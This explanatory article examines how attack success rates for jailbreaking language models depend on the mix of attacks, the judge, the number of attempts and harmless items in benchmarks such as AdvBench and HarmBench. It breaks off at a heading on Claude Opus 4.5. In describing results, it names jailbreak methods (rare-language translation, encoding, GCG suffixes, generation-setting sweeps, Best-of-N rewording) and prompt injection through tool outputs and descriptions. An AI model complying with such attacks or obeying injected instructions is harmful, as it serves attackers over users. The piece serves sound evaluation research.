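# How the choice of attacks determines attack success rates for AI models

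## What an attack success rate measures

*Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, defines red teaming as probing AI systems for failures. Developers red-team their own models before release, and outside researchers do it afterwards. Much of this work concerns language models, which developers train to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a phishing website. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to fulfil a request its safeguards should block.

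The goal is the harmful request before anyone disguises it. The attack is whatever the tester does to the goal to get it past the safeguards. For example, the tester might translate the goal into a language that is rare in training data, wrap it in a story, or use a second model to reword it repeatedly until the target complies. The goals and attacks together make up the attack corpus. The judge decides whether a response counts as a success. It may be a person, another language model, or a simple rule, such as checking whether the response contains a refusal phrase. The attempt budget, K, is the number of tries the tester allows per goal before recording a failure.

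Red teaming used to produce mostly examples of failures. Increasingly it produces an attack success rate (ASR), which people use to argue that one model is safer than another, that a fix worked, or that a new jailbreak beats the old ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often don't support such conclusions.

### The formula and its hidden weights

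Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write down the common version. Take n goals. The model produces up to K responses for each one, and the judge J marks every response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Then:

ASR = (number of goals with at least one response that J marks 1) ÷ n

The ASR is the percentage of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester tries each of 50 goals 20 times and gets 30 harmful responses, each on a different goal. The ASR is 60%, although only 3% of the 1,000 responses were harmful.

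J and K can each change the result a lot. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of translation attacks scored 96.0% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Even if every tester used the same judge and budget, the make-up of the corpus would still affect the result, for purely arithmetic reasons.

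Call a goal together with the attack used on it an item, and sort the items into kinds, so that each item belongs to exactly one kind. Let w₁ be the share of the corpus that belongs to the first kind and f₁ the model's failure rate on that kind, and so on up to the last kind, m. Adding up the successes and dividing by the number of items gives:

ASR = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

The attack success rate is a weighted average of the failure rates f, which depend on the model (and on J and K). The weights w add up to 1 and depend on whoever built the corpus.

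A team can set these weights without meaning to. In *Measuring GEO Visibility*, Martinez (2026) studies a related problem, how to score the visibility of a brand or website in the answers of AI search engines, and points out that a plain average over a file of prompts weights each family of prompts by its size. A team that adds 200 paraphrases of one old trick to its corpus therefore raises the weight of that trick. How a team divides its testing time has a similar effect. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two 50-hour plans, one in which 50 testers each spend an hour trying many categories of attack and one in which five experts each spend ten hours on a single category. The first plan covers more of the ways a model can fail and the second produces harder attacks, so the same model could easily get two different scores.

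Some testers try several kinds of attack on the same goal and count the goal as broken if any of them works. The score is then still a weighted average over kinds of goal, but no longer an average over kinds of attack. It is at least as high as the success rate of the most successful kind of attack, and adding another attack can raise it but never lower it.

### When a ranking flips

In a hypothetical test, two models face old attacks, which have been public for years, and new ones. Model A fails on 10% of the old attacks and 40% of the new ones, while Model B fails on 20% of the old and 25% of the new. Model A might show this pattern if its developer had trained it on the old attacks.

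| Share of old attacks in the corpus | Model A | Model B | Lower ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 21% | A |
| 60% | 22% | 22% | tie |
| 20% | 34% | 24% | B |

If w is the share of old attacks, A's score minus B's is 15 − 25w percentage points. A therefore looks safer when more than 60% of the attacks are old, and B looks safer when less than 60% are. Both models are the same in every row, and the measurements are correct.

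Martinez works through a reversal of the same form and states that no set of shared weights can reverse the order if one system does better in every category, or ties in some and does better in the rest. This is because the gap between two models' overall scores is the weighted sum of their gaps on each kind of attack. If none of those gaps favours the second model, no mix of attacks can put it ahead. Conversely, if each model is strictly ahead on at least one kind of attack, a corpus made up almost entirely of a kind that one model handles better will put that model first.

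Comparing two models' attack success rates can be misleading if the models were tested on different sets of attacks. *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)* (Curtin and Klein, 1995) shows the same problem with death rates in two hypothetical towns. In the first town, 20, 40 and 60 people per thousand die each year among the young, the middle-aged and the old. In the second, the figures are 30, 50 and 70, so the death rate is higher at every age. Yet the second town's overall death rate is 40 per thousand, against 50 in the first, because only 10% of its people are over 64, compared with 60% in the first. Similarly, if two laboratories each test their own model on their own corpus, the model that is safer against every kind of attack can get the worse score because its corpus contains more of the kinds that usually succeed.

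The condition also depends on how finely one sorts the attacks. A model may do better than another on old attacks as a group and on new attacks as a group, but worse on one subtype. If the corpus contained enough attacks of that subtype, the two models' ranking would reverse.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Each model received exactly the same malicious text, either in a software tool's output or in the tool's description. Gemini-3-Flash failed 8.8% of the time when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 failed 54.9% of the time with the text in the output and 6.8% with it in the description. In a corpus that mixed the two placements, Gemini-3-Flash would fail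 more often than GPT-4.1 if tool-output attacks made up less than about 60% of the total, and less often if they made up more. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 models, 35 changed order between the two placements. The other 43 keep their order at any mix of the two.

In *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that use outside tools, ten of 13 models strongly resisted some of the 20 attack types and did badly on others. The success rate for one attack type ranged from about 3% to 84% depending on the model. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another benchmark for tool-using agents, failure rates varied considerably between five groups of attacks, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. So models often change order from one attack to another, but not always, and whether they do has to be checked for the particular models and attacks.

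The table of results in Nguyen and colleagues allows such a check. They ran eight attacks on the same 50 goals against Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, two older open models. Llama 2 had the lower ASR on all eight with both the refusal-phrase judge and the language-model judge, so no reweighting of those attacks could make Vicuna look safer under either judge. With the third judge, a trained classifier, Llama 2 did worse on only one attack, in which a second model keeps refining the prompt (60% against 44%), so the condition narrowly fails. If the other seven attacks counted equally, this one would have to make up more than half of the corpus before Vicuna came out ahead. A ranking that flips only under such a lopsided mix is more robust than one that flips at 60–40, but a yes-or-no check of the condition doesn't distinguish between them.

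### Can anyone choose the right weights?

Demographers also face this problem. Death rates depend heavily on age, so a fair comparison of two countries needs a common age mix. The standard solution, an idea that dates from 1844, is a weighted average of the rates in each age group, with weights taken from a published "standard population" (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Age Standardization in Health Statistics*).

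Agreeing on weights makes the numbers comparable but doesn't make the weights correct. When the World Health Organization drew up a new standard in 2001, Ahmad, Boschi-Pinto and colleagues (2001) conceded in *Age Standardization of Rates* that there was "clearly no conceptual justification for choosing one standard over another". In their comparison of male death rates from respiratory infections, Russia ranks ninth under one standard and 13th under two others. When the choice of standard changes a comparison, Curtin and Klein say not to use a summary rate for it at all, and to look at the age groups one by one. For attack corpora, that would mean publishing the failure rate on each kind of attack, which takes a tester almost no extra work.

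When the weights are unsettled, Martinez suggests that evaluators state the range of weights they would accept, justify it before looking at the results, and report the range of scores that follows. If old attacks could reasonably make up anything from 20% to 80% of the corpus, model A scores between 16% and 34% and model B between 21% and 24%. A's score minus B's then runs from −5 to +10 points, so the report should say that either model could have the higher rate. (Subtracting the two ranges would give −8 to +13, which is too wide because it compares the models on different corpora.)

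Models can also be compared by their worst rate instead of an average, since a real attacker will use whatever works rather than try old and new attacks in fixed proportions. The worst rate is 40% for A and 25% for B, so B is safer by this measure whatever the mix. Sakib and colleagues also computed this kind of worst case, and 15 of their 78 pairs changed order when they replaced the tool-output rate with the higher of the two rates. But the worst rate still depends on the corpus, because it covers only the attacks someone thought to include. If a third kind of attack succeeded against B half the time, A could become the safer model by this measure.

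### What the rate is an estimate of

The failure rates used so far are also estimates, made from a limited list of goals by an imperfect judge. In a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, most of them in its research arm, ask what these rates estimate. An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), took a harder line, stating that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The 2025 paper sets out conditions under which they can be compared.

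Suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on standard care. Suppose also that in a red-teaming study, a new jailbreak has a success rate of 65% on some system, compared with 40% for an older one. These figures describe what happened to these patients and these prompts. Someone who concludes that the new treatment is superior is also inferring that the difference would hold in the wider population of patients, and making a value judgement that three-year survival is a good enough yardstick, whatever the side effects or the price.

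Statisticians call the quantity in the wider population the estimand, and the figure from the study is an estimate of it. In a trial it is fairly clear what the population is. In red teaming someone has to specify it, and Chouldechova and colleagues propose to do so with what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts:

- A success criterion, s, which settles for any response to any goal whether the response is undesirable behaviour. It is an ideal, something like an expert ruling on whether a company's policy was broken. Testers rarely have direct access to it, and the judge J stands in for it.
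- A distribution of goals, 𝒟, which fixes what harmful requests are of interest and how often each occurs. The goals in the corpus stand in for it.
- A set of conditions, 𝒞, covering the attacker's resources, information and constraints. It fixes, for example, whether the attacker may develop an attack on the target model itself or has to carry one over from a different model.

The ASR estimates α, the probability that an attack under conditions 𝒞 on a goal drawn from the distribution 𝒟 succeeds according to the criterion s. Defining α also requires a rule for combining several attempts on one goal.

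Martinez distinguishes two ways to interpret the weights. If a team has defined its population in advance, such as the attacks its users will send next year, then a corpus with 80% old attacks and one with 20% are both attempts to represent that population, and at least one is biased. If each corpus instead defines its own population, both scores can be correct. Model A is then safer against one population and Model B against the other, and neither is safer overall.

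The first requirement for comparing two rates is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the quantities being estimated. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show which drug works better. Chouldechova and colleagues find much the same flaw in published jailbreak comparisons, such as those that allow one method a single try per goal and another method hundreds. More data and confidence intervals don't fix this flaw, because they deal with chance variation in the estimates rather than with what the researchers chose to estimate.

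The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that the observed rates must accurately measure their estimands. The listed goals must really be harmful, and the judge must agree with the success criterion closely enough, and to a similar degree for each model compared. Similarly, if the records office in the trial missed more deaths in the treated group than in the other, a useless drug would look effective.

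Running the same test on two models does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a system on the benchmark's own prompts, the old and new versions' scores no longer measure the same thing. An identical test is also not always necessary. Measuring toxic speech in Canada, for example, requires a single definition but different instruments for English and French. A precise measurement can also be invalid. If a team defined undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", it could count those responses without error, but the count would not measure safety.

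The hard part in practice is specifying 𝒟. Standard populations in health statistics are based on census data, but there is no census of attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one case where the distribution has a clear meaning, the harmful requests that appear in real use of a deployed system. They contrast it with lists of prompts that may have been chosen by "rather arbitrary heuristics". Even data from real use goes out of date quickly, because attackers drop what has stopped working. The framework requires people who build a corpus to say which population they mean, so that others can dispute the choice, but it doesn't supply the right weights.

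The paper also states a limit to this argument. Much red teaming is meant to find failures, not to measure how common they are. One harmful response proves that a model can produce it, and a tester who finds a weakness nobody had thought of has learned something valuable even without a distribution of goals. The two requirements apply once someone turns the findings into a rate and compares it with another.

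The next nine cases examine whether rankings of real models and attacks stay the same when the requests, attacks, attempt budget or judge change. They also test proposed remedies, such as modeling prompt difficulty statistically or measuring the money or expert hours a jailbreak takes, to see whether any measure of robustness is independent of the corpus.

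## The 160-prompt comparison: requests that were not harmful

A request tests a model's safeguards only if fulfilling it would do harm. Chu, Liu and colleagues ran 17 jailbreak methods against eight models on 160 requests in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), and some of those requests were harmless. They merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of forbidden use, with ten requests in each. They picked some requests from earlier datasets, had a language model generate others and screened the results by hand. Two people then checked that every request violated the policy for its category.

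The researchers also put each request to each model with no attack. GPT-4 judged each answer and counted it as a success if it supplied what was requested. Llama 2 7B had the lowest success rate, 31%, and Vicuna 7B the highest, 52%. The average across the eight models was 41%.

Those are very high rates for plain requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, introduced a set of harmful instructions called AdvBench and tested some of the same models on it. With no attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the instructions, GPT-4 with 8.0% and PaLM 2 with none. On the 160 requests, the rates were 44%, 38% and 47%, respectively. The judges differed, and the model versions may have too, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

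Six of the 16 categories accounted for more than three quarters of the no-attack successes: well-being infringement, adult content, political activities, impersonation, unauthorized practice and AI usage disclosure. Their no-attack success rates ranged from 78% to 94%, while no other category exceeded 34%. Without these six, the average no-attack rate would fall from 41% to about 15%.

A model with weak safeguards would answer harmful requests even without an attack, so a high no-attack rate doesn't prove that the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore read them. Three of those under adult content were for tips on using adult dating apps, an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work, and information on how people who make adult content manage their online presence. Answering these would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. In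 measurement theory, this is a failure of content validity, meaning that the items on a test don't represent what the test is supposed to measure.

### The ten political requests

Chu and colleagues noted that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten political requests against the version of the policy that was probably in force at the time. Under that version, users could not "perform or facilitate" political campaigning or lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two.

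Eight of the ten requests begin with "can you" or "could you", and most of these can be read as questions about what the model is able to do. A model can answer that it is able to write campaign emails without writing any. Some requests also leave out the word "political", so "campaign" could equally mean a marketing campaign. Others are questions about how a person would do something, and the verdict on these depends on whether general advice counts as "facilitating".

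The re-examination also covered Llama 3's answers, which Chu and colleagues had published as examples. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. In three cases it asked for more details. When asked for persuasive phone scripts, it produced a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and district. None of the ten answers broke OpenAI's policy on a strict reading, but all seven borderline answers broke it on the broadest reading. The same answers could therefore give a success rate anywhere from 0% to 70% for this category.

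This was one team's reading of ten requests, so it doesn't show what share of all 160 were harmless, but it does show that the original check by two annotators was too weak. A request can seem to belong in its category because it is on a forbidden topic, even if it doesn't ask for anything forbidden.

### A floor under every score

Suppose a share h of the goals is harmless and every model answers all of them. If a model fails on a share f of the harmful goals, then:

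ASR = h + (1 − h)f

The attack success rate can't fall below h, the share of goals that are harmless, however safe the model is. The gap between two models also shrinks to (1 − h) times their gap on the harmful goals. If 30% of the goals are harmless, a model that complies with 2% of the harmful ones scores 31.4%, and a model that complies with 20% scores 44%. The second model is ten times as likely to comply with a harmful request, but its score is only 1.4 times as high.

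Results for Llama 2 and Vicuna allow a rough check of this formula. With no attack and a language-model judge, Nguyen and colleagues measured 0% for Llama 2 and 24% for Vicuna on 50 AdvBench requests. If 31% of Chu and colleagues' requests were harmless and the rest resembled AdvBench, the formula gives 31% for Llama 2 and about 48% for Vicuna. The measured rates were 31% and 52%. The two studies used different judges, so the close match may be partly luck.

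Models often stop answering harmless requests when someone adds an attack, but the formula assumes that they still answer. AIM, a jailbreak text that circulated online, had a 0% success rate on Llama 3, which had answered 39% of the same requests without it. Presumably Llama 3 detected the jailbreak and refused every request that included it. The table shows averages calculated from the rates that Chu and colleagues published.

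| Categories | No attack, eight models | Under attack, eight models | Under attack, Vicuna | Under attack, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six with high no-attack rates | 85% | 64% | 77% | 85% |
| The other ten | 15% | 43% | 68% | 45% |

In the first row, attacks made the models less likely to give the requested answer. GPT-4 also has a higher success rate than Vicuna in each of these six categories and a lower one in each of the other ten. A likely reason is that several attacks encode the request or translate it into Zulu, which GPT-4 can read and Vicuna mostly can't. When Vicuna fails to understand a harmless question, the score records this as safety. (Five of the 17 methods could not be used on GPT-4 because they need more access to the model, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same attacks.)

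GPT-4's rate is about 12 points lower than Vicuna's across all 16 categories, and 23 points lower on the ten categories with mostly harmful requests. If the six permissive categories had made up more than about three quarters of the set, Vicuna would have looked like the safer model.

The same problem undermines comparisons between categories. Chu and colleagues concluded that political requests are easier to jailbreak than requests about terrorism. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving someone a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another, where the difference in scores could come from the difficulty of the questions.

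### Four sets that researchers reuse

Most researchers take their goals from an existing set. Four of the best-known sets are AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all from 2023 or 2024.

| Set | Harmful goals | Where the goals come from | Goals with no near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Mostly or entirely written by a language model | 11% |
| HarmBench | 159 to 321, depending on the study | A more concise successor to AdvBench | 84% |
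| JailbreakBench | 100, each paired with a harmless request | Partly new, partly from earlier sets | Not measured |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 70% new, the rest from earlier sets | Not measured, but checked for distinctness |

The last column comes from *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), which audited the first two sets. The audit counts two goals as near-duplicates if their similarity score is at least 0.85 out of 1.

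Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test whether adding one string of text to many different harmful instructions could make a model comply with all of them. They wrote that they did not want to open a debate about what models should be allowed to say, and that most models would refuse these instructions if given them directly. The instructions cover themes such as cybercrime, discrimination and misinformation. Whether they resembled what real attackers ask hardly mattered for the original purpose, but it matters more when someone uses the set to rank models by safety.

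HarmBench sorts its goals into seven categories by subject and four by function, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026). But "HarmBench" doesn't always refer to the same list, so two papers can report success rates on it for different sets of goals. *TwinBreak* (2025), a paper on a jailbreak method, describes it as having 200 prompts. *HELM Safety*, a collection of safety tests from Stanford by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, uses 321. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) uses 159, leaving out requests that involve copyright or depend on added context.

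In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier prompt sets for containing requests that were vague, unanswerable or not really forbidden. One older set included a question about whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Another included a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT in response. They chose six categories that five providers' policies all prohibit, such as violence and disinformation, and included at least 50 prompts in each. They kept only distinct prompts that leading models refused and that had a checkable answer.

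This kind of vetting solves the problem of the floor, but it has two drawbacks. A set that contains only requests current models refuse will, by construction, have a no-attack rate close to zero for those models, and it will omit any harmful request they already answer. Souly and colleagues also required that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that publishing answers would not create a new danger. That excludes the requests where a model's help would matter most, which need expert review.

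Golchin and Wetter counted the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found a lot of openly incriminating language, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". People with bad intentions rarely announce them like this. Models may refuse such requests because of the wording, in which case a low no-attack rate overstates how safe they are. The harmless requests in Chu and colleagues' set instead make models look less safe than they are.

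### What duplicates do to a rate

Souly and colleagues noted that 24 of AdvBench's 520 goals ask for instructions for making a bomb. Whether a model gives these instructions can therefore change its score by up to 4.6 percentage points, while a goal that appears only once can change it by 0.2. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's goals are nearly identical to another at a similarity of 0.95, and more than 11% are almost exact copies. At a threshold of 0.85, 11% of AdvBench's goals had no near-duplicate, compared with about 94% of the problems in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

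Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make models look safer than they are. This is true if the models refuse the repeated requests. But if an attack works well on requests about bombs, the 24 copies raise its success rate.

Duplicates also make a rate look more precise than it is. With 520 separate goals and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. If the set consisted of 130 requests, each asked four times with the same result, the margin would be about 9 points. Duplicates can also undermine tests of whether an attack generalizes. Zou and colleagues tuned an attack on 25 instructions and tried it on 100 others, succeeding 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. Because the set has so many near-copies, some of the 100 may have been rewordings of the 25.

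Many researchers deal with this by using only 50 of the 520 requests. Nguyen and colleagues did so in October 2026, with a subset that earlier work had adopted to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. A shorter list also saves computing time. Chu and colleagues needed an average of 2,162 minutes per model to run GCG, Zou and colleagues' attack, on 160 requests. At that speed, 520 requests would take almost five days and 50 would take about 11 hours. But with only 50 requests, each one accounts for 2 percentage points of the success rate, and the margin of error near a 50% success rate is about 14 points either way. Removing duplicates also doesn't fix unrealistic wording.

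### Are these sets still in use?

Golchin and Wetter found in 2026 that more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or the main sets derived from them, including JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Papers can cite a dataset without using it, but other surveys also suggest that these sets are widely used. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 prominent jailbreak studies published since 2022. At least 23 had used AdvBench or part of it, and at least seven of those had used 50 requests.

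Huang and colleagues suspect that researchers stick with AdvBench because their predecessors used it and they want comparable results. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) defends the choice on similar grounds, saying that a fixed list of explicit requests keeps differences in the prompts from causing differences between attacks. That is a good reason to use it when comparing several attacks on the same model, but it doesn't make the resulting rate a good estimate of how the model would respond to real attackers.

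No single set has replaced the old ones, and the newer sets mostly reuse their questions. Huang and colleagues started with 1,823 questions from six existing datasets, including the four above, and kept 200, most of which they rewrote. They found four common defects: questions that models don't refuse, contrived scenarios, ambiguous questions, and questions that only sound harmful. The last kind might ask how to do something "illegally" when the answer would be the same without that word. On the new set, the most successful attack scored about 30%, although some attacks had reached more than 90% on older benchmarks. The team also introduced a stricter scoring system with partial marks, so the cleaner questions don't explain the whole drop.

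*SoK* (2025) pooled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Pooling gives broad coverage but carries over any flaws in the sources, and the largest sources dominate any unweighted average.

The 160 requests are also still in use. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tests how well automated judges agree with people, and one of its two datasets uses 260 questions from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, the later name of Chu and colleagues' study. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so the other 160 are presumably the full original set. If so, some of the "successful jailbreaks" that the judges are meant to recognise may be ordinary answers to harmless questions.

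### When borderline requests are useful

Chu and colleagues drew their categories from usage policies and interpreted the high rates as a sign that models don't follow those policies. One could defend the borderline requests because a company may forbid uses that are not obviously harmful, such as tailored campaign emails. Its customers and regulators may want to know whether the model refuses such requests.

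This defence works if the model's developer has such a rule, the request asks for something the rule forbids, and the judge applies the rule. The 160-prompt study meets these conditions only in part. Vicuna and ChatGLM3 had no detailed usage policy. Most of the political requests did not clearly ask for a forbidden act, and the judge checked whether the answer gave the user what they wanted, not whether it broke a policy.

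Policy compliance also needs a separate score. Huang and colleagues put 20 of their 200 questions into a separate group on topics where companies take different positions, such as financial advice and political engagement, and tested each model only on the topics that applied to it. Each topic has only four questions, so the results for any one topic are very rough. Kaiyom and colleagues also use separate tests, one with 100 plainly unsafe prompts and another with 450 safe and unsafe prompts that probes edge cases. The second test scores helpfulness as well as harm, so a model can't get a perfect result by refusing everything.

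## One attempt or hundreds: how the attempt count changes the score

Even if every request in a test set is clearly harmful, the score depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced generation exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings a model uses to choose its next word. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, which uses the model's internal calculations to find text to add to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

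Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two attacks had very different numbers of tries. For generation exploitation, the team drew eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to rule on. For GCG, the team refined the added string for 500 steps and then drew a single response. So 0.89 is roughly the share of goals on which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while 0.31 is the share on which a single response was harmful. A fairer comparison would have also given GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produced along the way.

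### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose an attack has a chance p of succeeding on a goal each time, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 98%, so an attack that nearly always fails on a single try can get a nearly perfect score if it is allowed enough tries. When p is small, the chance of at least one success passes one half after about 0.7/p tries, which is 69 tries for a 1% chance per try and about 690 for a 0.1% chance.

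To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B and 13B with the original 100 requests, this time drawing 49 responses per request with each of the 49 combinations of settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 for almost all combinations and changed only at the highest temperatures, which make the model's word choices most random. But the best-of-49 ASR rose steadily as the settings allowed more randomness.

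A made-up example shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. Its one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. At a higher temperature, it answers each of the first 20 on 80% of tries and each of the other 80 on 5% of tries. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is now about 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly found that randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests and raised it slightly above zero on others. Over 49 tries, a slight chance is often enough to produce at least one success.

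Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 unmodified requests from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and the success rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had sent the unmodified requests only once, but had allowed each of their 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request. The best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on this model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

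This result probably overstates somewhat how well plain repetition works, because the harmless requests in the set help it more than they help the jailbreaks. Without those requests, the gap might be wider. Still, a jailbreak that needs 50 tries deserves credit only if it beats 50 tries with no jailbreak, and few papers make that comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a tougher baseline, the Best-of-N attack, which makes a small random change to the prompt before each try.

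Readers often can't correct for the number of attempts themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Recomputing a rate for a different number of attempts also requires a record of every attempt, which few teams keep.

### Two corpora with the same one-shot rate

How much the ASR grows from one attempt to many depends on how difficulty varies across the goals, as well as on the model and the attack. Each corpus in this table has a one-shot ASR of 5%.

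| Corpus | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal breaks on 5% of tries | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Half the goals break on 10% of tries, the rest never | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 5% of goals always break, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If tries are independent and the average one-shot rate across goals is r, the best-of-K rate can be anywhere from r to 1 − (1 − r)^K. It is lowest when attacks on each goal either always succeed or always fail, and highest when all goals are equally difficult. With r = 5% and K = 100, the range is 5% to 99.4%, so a one-shot rate alone is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

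The number of attempts can also change which of two models looks worse. Suppose that model C always complies with 5% of the goals and never with the rest, while model D complies with every goal on 2% of tries. With one try per goal, C looks worse, at 5% against 2%. From the third try on, D looks worse, and after 100 tries its rate is 87% while C's is still 5%. Both rankings are accurate, because C's safeguards always fail on a few requests, while D's occasionally fail on any request.

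### Why the hardest goals set the pace

The share of goals that remain unbroken after K tries is easier to analyze than the share that have broken. If each try has a chance p of breaking a goal, the chance that the goal remains unbroken shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^K. Across a corpus, the unbroken share shrinks more slowly, because the easy goals break early and the hard ones remain. After K tries, the unbroken goals are mostly those with less than about a 1/K chance of breaking per try. Plotting the unbroken share against K therefore shows roughly how many hard goals the corpus contains.

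Hughes and colleagues, who introduced the Best-of-N attack in 2024, found that its success rate seemed to follow a power law, in which the share of goals that survive K tries falls in proportion to K^(−a) for a fixed exponent a. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the number of tries halves the survivors. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of this kind by assuming that the goals' success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the number of goals with a chance below some small x is proportional to x^a, which gives the law its exponent. The paper uses the law to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries from results at 100 tries.

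*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the exponent is fixed. It uses a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a valley and must jump a barrier to escape. Here the valley is the AI model's safe behavior. The chance that a reworded request gets a harmful answer is e^(−α − η/T), capped at 1, where α is a barrier that depends on the goal, η is a second barrier that varies randomly between rewordings, and T is the temperature. For a given AI model, five numbers describe how the barriers vary across goals and rewordings.

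In this model, the logarithm of a goal's success chance roughly follows a bell curve. This gives fewer extremely hard goals than a power law requires, so the share of goals that have resisted every attempt falls increasingly faster than any fixed power law predicts. Biroli tested this on 400 AdvBench requests with two Qwen models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred. With its five numbers fitted on 100 rewordings per request, the bell-curve version predicted the share of requests still resisting after up to 10,000 rewordings to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta version was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 2 on the other.

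Halder and colleagues had reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth at large budgets. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Any finite set has one hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that request and falls exponentially. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the change came earlier in the smaller ones. The timing also depended on the judge. For the smaller Qwen model, the change came at roughly 100 tries with a lenient judge, while Biroli's model puts it at about 20,000 with a strict one.

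The effect of spread is easy to see in two of the fitted models. The median goal had about a 6% chance of breaking per try for Llama 3.1 8B and 5% for Qwen2.5 3B. But difficulty varied much more for Llama, and by Biroli's formula about 14% of its goals would survive 100 tries, compared with 3% for Qwen. (This doesn't mean that Llama is safer, because Biroli tuned the strength of the attack separately for each model.)

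These results warrant caution. Biroli used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most of the experiments the "rewording" was random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt, though random changes to the characters gave a similar pattern. The lenient judge flagged 4.4% of responses as harmful and the strict one 0.3%. In a blind check of responses from the smaller Qwen model, people agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's flags, against 79% of the strict judge's. Over repeated attempts, false flags accumulate just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one recorded jailbreak.

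Biroli's two barriers also show that "100 tries" can mean different things. An attacker could send 100 rewordings once each, or ten rewordings ten times each. At first, repeating one rewording works about as well as making a new one. The returns then diminish, because a rewording with a high barrier remains unlikely to work however often the attacker sends it. According to the fitted values, returns start to diminish after about 15 repeats for Gemma 2 9B and almost immediately for Llama.

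### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

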